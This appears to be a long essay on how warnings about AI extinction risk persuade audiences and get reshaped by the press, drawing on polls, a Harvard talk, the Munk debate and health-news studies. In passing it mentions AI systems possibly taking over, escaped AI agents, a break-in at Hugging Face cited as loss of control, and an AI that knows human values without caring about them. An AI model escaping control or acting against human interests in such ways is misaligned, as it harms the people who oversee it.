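All eleven texts scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 on average for how compelling they were. The text about music, which was unrelated to AI risk, ranked third. It ranked third from last at raising estimates of the risk, ahead of two real arguments.

AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. But the text makes a decent case that AI will help to produce music, and participants asked how compelling it was may have rated that case. If so, the question was flawed, and the change in people's estimates is a better measure. That measure is noisy too. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

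The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control, such as people with conflicting values gaining great power, or AI providing catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a rival agent came next. This fits the later polls, in which more Americans feared people using AI than AI acting by itself. But only about 45 people read each text in the main poll, and about 16 of them would have changed their answer, so the exact ranking is very unreliable.

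The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners and news reports often rely on it. A reader's comment below the post offers a good explanation. Participants read that experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". Most had started with higher estimates, so the argument gave them a reason to lower them. They may have understood it correctly. The same text might raise estimates among people who start at 1%.

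### An hour of argument at Harvard

At the March 2026 event at Harvard, Soares answered objections to his argument. He first spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data and may interpret human values better. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

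The average estimate among the 89 people who answered both questionnaires rose by about 6 points, but Kestin and Soares found large differences depending on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
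| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 60% represents nine people, and two experts moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but accept that two people are weak evidence.

All the groups started with about the same estimates, and by the end the newcomers tended to be more worried than the people who knew the subject well. If hearing the case that AI could cause extinction raised estimates permanently, people who had already heard a great deal of it should have started higher. Perhaps the effect of a first hearing fades, or perhaps people who follow the subject for years also come across the counterarguments. Either would suggest that part of the 12-point rise won't last.

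Besides the self-selected audience, the lack of a control group and the speaker's role as co-author, the survey has less obvious weaknesses. Of the 129 people who filled in the first questionnaire, 40 don't appear among the matched answers to the second. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early, the survey overstates the rise. People also chose from seven ranges, so moving one step in the middle of the scale counted as a change of 20 points. They reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when those surprised by the talk might well have decided that they had known very little.

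### Why the two results can both be right

The estimates fell in the AI Impacts polls and rose at Harvard, although people encountered objections in both. These findings can both hold if the effect of an objection depends on how it is presented. The polls listed counterarguments without answering them, while at Harvard an informed advocate replied to each one immediately. Allen and O'Keefe distinguished between answered and unanswered objections, and both results point in the direction their meta-analyses would predict.

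The two cases also differed in several other ways. The Harvard audience listened for an hour to someone they had come to hear, while the poll participants read a short text from a stranger. No second Harvard audience heard the talk without the objections, so nobody knows whether answering them helped, and estimates might have risen even more if Kestin had left them out.

#### When an opponent raises the objections

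A speaker usually gets the last word when a moderator raises an objection, but not when an opponent does. At the Munk Debate in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't.

Two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate, and Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% changed their opinion, with the shift going to the sceptics. The 3% is probably the difference between two totals, so more people may have switched, in opposite directions. The forum discussion *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* adds that the voting system failed at the end, so some people may not have cast a second vote. Still, very few people seem to have changed their minds, although 92%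 had said beforehand that they might.

One participant in that discussion thought Bengio and Tegmark should have used something like inoculation, by listing at the start the replies they expected from the other side and explaining why each one fails. That seems sensible, but in the suggested script they also told the audience that nobody had produced a compelling counterargument in ten years. A listener who found even one of LeCun's points compelling would then have caught them exaggerating.

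The exchange about human values shows how hard it can be to refute an objection completely. By one participant's account, Mitchell argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know what we want. The participant replied that it might know and not care, much as people understand that evolution gave them a sex drive for reproduction and use contraception anyway. Another participant answered that there is no proof it won't care. The first reply refutes the claim that intelligence alone guarantees safety, but it doesn't show that a dangerous AI is likely. A writer who presents it as settling the matter is overstating what it shows.

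### What a writer owes readers

If unanswered objections reduce belief, a campaigner has a reason to leave them out. One reader of the AI Impacts post called it embarrassing, "as a human", that a few counterarguments could reverse the result, and proposed putting a response after each counterargument.

The reversal isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate, or odds of 1 to 4, then reads a good argument that multiplies the odds by 1.5 and an objection that halves them. (All the figures are invented.)

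| What the reader has seen | Odds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The argument | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| The argument and the objection | 0.75 to 4 | 16% |
| Both, plus an answer that removes most of the objection's force | 1.2 to 4 | 23% |

Although the argument is sound, a reader who sees it with the objection is right to end up less worried than before. Suppose the writer knows the objection, agrees that it deserves this weight and has no answer to it. Leaving it out would keep the reader at 27% when everything the writer knows supports 16%, and that 11-point difference would be the result of concealment even if every sentence in the message were true.

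*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* finds little conflict between honesty and persuasion here, because a responsible arguer answers objections to the conclusion, and answering them usually persuades better than ignoring them. It treats mentioning an objection without answering it as a failure of that responsibility, though perhaps a less dubious one than leaving the objection out. It also reports that strong arguments outperform weak ones by more when people examine a message closely, so a writer with a good case risks little by drawing attention to the other side.

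This works for objections that have good answers. The difficult ones in the AI debate don't, because nobody yet knows, for example, whether training on human data will make advanced systems safe. A writer who admits that isn't dodging anything. What the writer can still do is tell readers how much the objection matters:

> Some researchers are less worried than we are because today's AI systems learn from human writing and seem to understand what people value. That is a reason for hope, and it is why we put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and not 30%. But a system can know what people want without caring about it, and nobody can yet reliably check whether the system a company has built does care.

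Both figures are invented. The last sentence answers part of the objection, and the 10% reflects how much weight the writer gives the rest. No experiment has tested whether readers would treat the objection as answered or open. If they treat it as open, the message will be somewhat less persuasive, and a writer who wants readers to hold an accurate belief should accept that.

Inoculation gives writers a reason to pick a weak objection, since it is easy to refute and refuting it still protects readers against others. But readers who see only "Some people think AI is just like the *Terminator* films" will think the sceptics have nothing better. It is fairer to choose the objection that most lowered the writer's own estimate of the risk, and to word it in a way that LeCun or Mitchell would accept.

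A ten-second advertisement has no room for counterarguments, and viewers don't expect balance from one. The best objection belongs beside the claim on the page the advertisement links to, where there is space for it and where people have clicked through to find the reasons.

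## What the press does with warnings, qualifiers and expert sources

Most people meet a warning about AI in a headline or a shared post and never see the author's full reasons and doubts. Qualifiers such as "if" and "I think" don't help them unless journalists pass them on. The best evidence on whether journalists do comes from health news, where researchers can compare a scientific paper with the press release about it and the stories that followed.

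### From the paper to the news story

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 news stories based on them, with the original papers. They graded claims about cause and effect by strength. The weakest claim, for example, is that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, and stronger ones are that it "might increase", "can increase" or "increases" the risk. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if its main claim was stronger than the paper's.

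A third of press releases about studies that had found only a correlation exaggerated the findings. When a release exaggerated, 81% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the press releases universities sent them. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety's own press release was the first to exaggerate the 2023 statement on extinction.

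Caveats can also pass from press releases into news stories. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) added releases from leading journals, bringing the total to 996, and looked for caveats, such as a sentence explaining that the study couldn't show cause and effect.

| What happened | Release had a caveat | Release had none |
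|---|---|---|
| A release claiming a link between two things led to news | 63% | 47% |
| A release giving advice led to news | 48% | 56% |
| A story claiming a link contained a caveat | 46% | 10% |
| A story giving advice contained a caveat | 47% | 8.5% |

These figures offer little support for press officers' common fear that a caveat will reduce coverage. Only about one release in seven contained a caveat, and even when one did, more than half the stories left it out.

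These are correlations, and releases with caveats may have differed in other ways. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial to test whether caution itself makes a difference (*Claims of causality in health news*). Nine press offices sent them 312 releases just before publication. For a random selection, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect, or both. The offices could refuse, and accepted 66 of the 111 suggested sentences.

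News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to adjust a press release's wording, and 52% of the time when they had not. Statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories in the first group and 10% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The same share of releases, 55%, made the news in both groups.

The effects were small partly because many press offices had started to write more cautiously without being asked. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, a follow-up study, suggests that they had taken notice of the earlier research. When Adams and colleagues instead compared releases by their final content, 60% of headlines matched the evidence if the release did and 32% if it didn't. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit because it is no longer random.

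AI researchers often post warnings on X, and reporters quote the posts without going through a press office. The researchers then do the press officer's job themselves, usually with no one to suggest more careful wording.

### Do qualifiers bore people?

A writer might leave out a caveat for fear of boring readers. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested whether caveats make readers less interested, using short news stories about health and psychology. Some stories ended with a sentence saying that the scientists wanted more research, and some also explained why.

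On a scale from 0 to 100, the general caveat lowered readers' estimates of the researchers' confidence by 14 points (d = 0.90). Adding the explanation lowered them by 19 (d = 1.18). Readers' interest did not change, and the data were more than eight times as likely if caveats had no effect on interest as if they had one. In a later experiment testing whether the interest question could detect a difference, stories on appealing topics scored 10 points higher than stories on dull ones, while caveats changed the score by less than a quarter of a point.

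Even caveats that didn't limit the finding made the researchers seem less confident, though the effect (d = 0.21) was much smaller than that of real caveats. One story reported that testosterone reduces empathy, then gave as a "caveat" that it also activated a brain area that responds to faces. People evidently react to the word "caveat" as well as to what follows it. A vague disclaimer on an AI warning could therefore make its author sound unsure without telling readers what the doubt is.

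Editors decide which stories readers see, so Bott and colleagues also asked 29 journalism students to pick newsworthy press releases in a mock newsroom. Neither caveats nor a "may" in the headline affected their choices. The students mostly cited the size of the audience, the novelty of the finding or its appeal as their reasons. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and working editors may have habits that journalism courses don't teach.

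On social media, however, expressing uncertainty may reduce how widely a message spreads. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to score the uncertainty of more than two million posts about research findings on Twitter, now X. Among posts by the same person, one that was a standard deviation more uncertain got about 4% fewer retweets. People whose posts were more uncertain in general got about 10% fewer, but they may have differed from other users in many other ways.

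In a follow-up experiment, 292 people read posts that ChatGPT had rewritten to sound certain or uncertain. They were less willing to share the uncertain versions (d = 0.22) and trusted them less (d = 0.39). But the rewriting was heavy-handed. In one post, the certain version said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" a benefit, while the uncertain version said it "suggests" that a product "might potentially" have that benefit. The uncertain versions scored about three and a half standard deviations higher on uncertainty than the average real post, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a single "probably" affects sharing or trust.

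The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Bott and colleagues put the caveat at the end of a story and asked people how interesting they found it. Stavrova and colleagues put the hedges inside a one-sentence claim and asked whether people would pass it on. Neither tested warnings about AI. If the 4% drop applied to them too, a post that would have got 1,000 shares would get 960, which seems a small loss if the hedges let the author say what they believe.

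### One warning in three headlines

On 26 November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at the evaluator METR, posted an open letter on X called "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". Its central claim compares humanity's chance of being "destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" to a coin toss. Jurkovic put a condition, "Absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", and the qualifier "I think" before the estimate.

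*AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the sentence in full. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) and Pudhari News' Marathi-language *AI SAFETY ALERT* covered the same letter.

| Text | Condition | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic's letter | no substantial, deliberate slowdown | similar to a coin toss | humanity destroyed or disempowered |
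| Faisal's headline | "Without a Slowdown" | "Coin Toss" | humanity doesn't survive |
| Deccan Chronicle's headline | none | 50% | unspecified "risk to humanity" |
| Pudhari News' headline | none | asks what the percentage is | people lose their human rights |

All three headlines attribute the warning to one researcher, not to experts in general. The worst change is the loss of the condition that no slowdown happens. If Jurkovic saw a 60% chance of no slowdown, and a 10% risk even with one (both figures are invented), the overall risk would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. A headline figure of 50% would overstate that by almost half.

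The coverage also changed the outcomes the letter describes. "Survival" is narrower than the letter's warning, because people could survive being disempowered, and losing one's human rights sounds like a legal problem. Changes can also weaken a warning. The letter gives a 5 to 20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, for example because an AI system has taken over. The summary under Faisal's headline calls this "major disruption", a phrase that also covers much less serious events, such as a rail strike.

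The coverage of Hubinger's estimate in September went wrong in other ways. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) and *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (The News International, 2026) left the number out of their headlines. The plurals "insiders" and "researchers" are defensible because Coxon had also worked at Anthropic, though the words about killing all humans were Hubinger's. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) has a careful headline, but its summary attributes the claim to "people in the artificial intelligence industry", which a reader could easily take to mean most of them.

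None of these news headlines changed "could" to "will". The closest example is a rebuttal by Marcus, who denies in its title that AI "is going to" kill everyone by 2030, although Coxon had written only that the people building AI believe it could. It is much harder to refute a claim that something "could" happen, so critics have a reason to answer a firmer claim than the one made.

Dropping a "could" doesn't always distort the meaning, either. McGreevy's headline gives AI an "over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'" and leaves out the "could" that came before "kill all humans" in Hubinger's post. The headline is probably closer to what Hubinger meant, because the doubt is already in the percentage.

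### When the evidence is that experts agree

"Experts say" gives readers a reason to believe a claim as well as a source for it, since people who can't judge the claim themselves may reasonably rely on those who can. That reason is strongest when nearly all the experts agree. A meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination measured the effect of telling people that scientists agree. It reports effect sizes as g, which is almost the same as d.

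One message about scientific agreement raised people's estimates of that agreement by g = 0.55, but their own belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12. If we compared a random person who saw the message with a random person who didn't, the first would give the higher estimate of agreement about 65% of the time, but would believe the claim more firmly only about 53% of the time. People can accept that scientists agree without adopting the scientists' view, at least straight after reading one message.

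The bigger problem for AI is that no such agreement exists. When the messages in those experiments gave a percentage, it was at least 82%. Nothing close to that share of AI researchers is known to expect a catastrophe, and the median answer in the 2023 survey was a 5% chance. A truthful message about expert opinion might even reduce concern, as it may have done in the AI Impacts polls.

A list of signatures is no substitute for a measure of expert consensus, because it doesn't show how many other experts would have refused to sign. Some of the experiments did count a message as a consensus message if it cited a large number of scientists, such as 300 experts behind a report. However, AI Impacts found about 20,000 researchers to invite to its survey, so the 350 or so signatures on the 2023 statement are compatible with almost any division of opinion among the rest.

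Phrases such as "people in the artificial intelligence industry" are risky because they can suggest to readers a consensus that no survey supports.

#### What an insider can testify to

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that the press hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because it assumed the people who build AI must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the interviewer could only express shock. Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

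Reporters could have separated Coxon's account of what colleagues believed from the forecast itself, a distinction that Marcus says the media too rarely draw.

A source's rank matters more for claims about a company's plans than for reports of what people say at lunch, which a junior employee can hear as well as a senior one. Some of the argument about Coxon's rank is therefore beside the point. Ball calls him a junior researcher, while Marcus thinks it absurd to call him entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

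A reporter could make this distinction in the story by writing "Coxon, who worked at both companies, says many of their staff fear AI could kill everyone", then asking someone else whether the fear is justified.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Several critics argued in the autumn of 2026 that readers should distrust these experts because of what they sell. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly thinks that stories of escaped AI agents win press coverage and impress investors. (The news site Zeteo published the essay as a pair with one by Nate Soares, who argued that the threat is real.)

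*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses the term *criti-hype* for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Jones accuses journalists of repeating round numbers and seldom asking for evidence. He or she also lists failed predictions by technology leaders, such as Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years. The list is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts from the industry. But Jones also counts loss of control among the fears that never came true, which is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face three months earlier.

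Serazio, a professor of communication, makes a milder version of this argument. He accepts that the risks can be real but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it, because a technology that could end civilisation also sounds capable of routine work such as answering emails. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He points out that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the alarmed open letter of March 2023.

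In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction lets executives avoid addressing the harms AI already does, whatever their motives or beliefs. She adds that this talk came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against such a distraction among ordinary readers, but Lennard's argument about timing is more about politicians.

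#### Do the warnings sell anything?

The evidence that fear attracts investment is weak. Investment did grow after the 2023 letter, but AI systems also improved greatly, and investors may have been responding to that. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, which doesn't fit the theory, though share prices can fall over a few days for many reasons.

Serazio's own research also gives reason to doubt the theory that warnings of extinction are marketing. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. In them AI organises book clubs and helps children write fan letters. If the threat of extinction sold chatbots, one might expect the commercials to hint at it. The critics could answer that the warnings are aimed at investors, who want power, while the commercials are aimed at customers, who want help. That is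 possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because commercials that don't mention doom would no longer count against it.

#### Speakers with less to sell

Some people who warn about AI have given up their place in the industry. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reports that Coxon decided to leave it altogether and wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Jurkovic works for a non-profit that tests AI systems but doesn't sell them.

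None of this rules out self-interest. A former employee may still own shares, a non-profit needs donors, and a warning can bring fame or sell books. The critics have interests too, and Jones's article appears on the website of a campaign against AI that asks for donations. But resigning costs an employee money, so it is a poor way to promote a product. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but admitting that the company has no plan to align a superintelligence would be a strange way to promote it.

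#### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Smoke alarm sellers profit from fear of fire, but house fires do happen. Motive does affect how much a warning should count as evidence, and the calculation below uses invented figures to illustrate by how much.

Suppose a reader thinks the danger has a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an executive has an 80% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't, because the executive welcomes the publicity either way. The warning multiplies the odds by 80/60, so the reader's estimate rises only to 13%. Now suppose a researcher who must resign to speak has a 40% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. That warning multiplies the reader's original odds by four, so the estimate rises from 10% to 31%.

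So the critics have a good reason to give executives' warnings little weight, but no reason to go below the 10% that the reader started with unless executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger. Proving that every warning was a sales pitch would not weaken the other evidence, such as tests of how AI systems behave.

Readers may already make this adjustment, as the conservatives in the Engagious groups perhaps did when warnings from company heads left them unmoved. A cleaner test would give people the same warning from different speakers, such as an AI executive, a researcher who has just resigned or a university professor, and mention in half the texts what the speaker stands to gain. Until campaigners know the result, the honest course is to state the interest openly, as in "Amodei, whose company sells AI, says the same". A reader who discovers the interest later may wonder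 why the writer left it out.

### A sentence that keeps its qualifier

A sub-editor usually writes the headline, and Adams and colleagues point out that sub-editors are one step further from the original text than the journalist who writes the story. The source can't write the headline but can make the most quotable sentence accurate by itself.

In his post, Hubinger put "AI could kill all humans" in one sentence and the 10% probability in the next, so anyone could quote the claim without the number. A single sentence would have kept them together: "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years."

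Jurkovic did put everything into one sentence, but it ran to 33 words, and the condition came in an opening phrase that an editor could cut without breaking the grammar. A version that is harder to cut makes the condition the subject:

> I think failing to slow AI down means a coin toss on whether humans still run the world in 2031.

An editor can still paraphrase this wording, and it omits "substantial", which matters if only a large slowdown would help. But an editor can't just cut "failing to slow AI down" from the front, because the rest isn't a sentence. The wording also makes a usable headline: "Failing to slow AI is a coin toss for humanity, researcher says".

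The same applies to press releases. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, most of the added caveats went into the running text rather than quotations, because there was rarely time for scientists to approve new quotes. A scientist who supplies the quote can include the qualifier from the start. Before sending it, they can delete each phrase in turn and check whether they would be willing to see what remains under their name.
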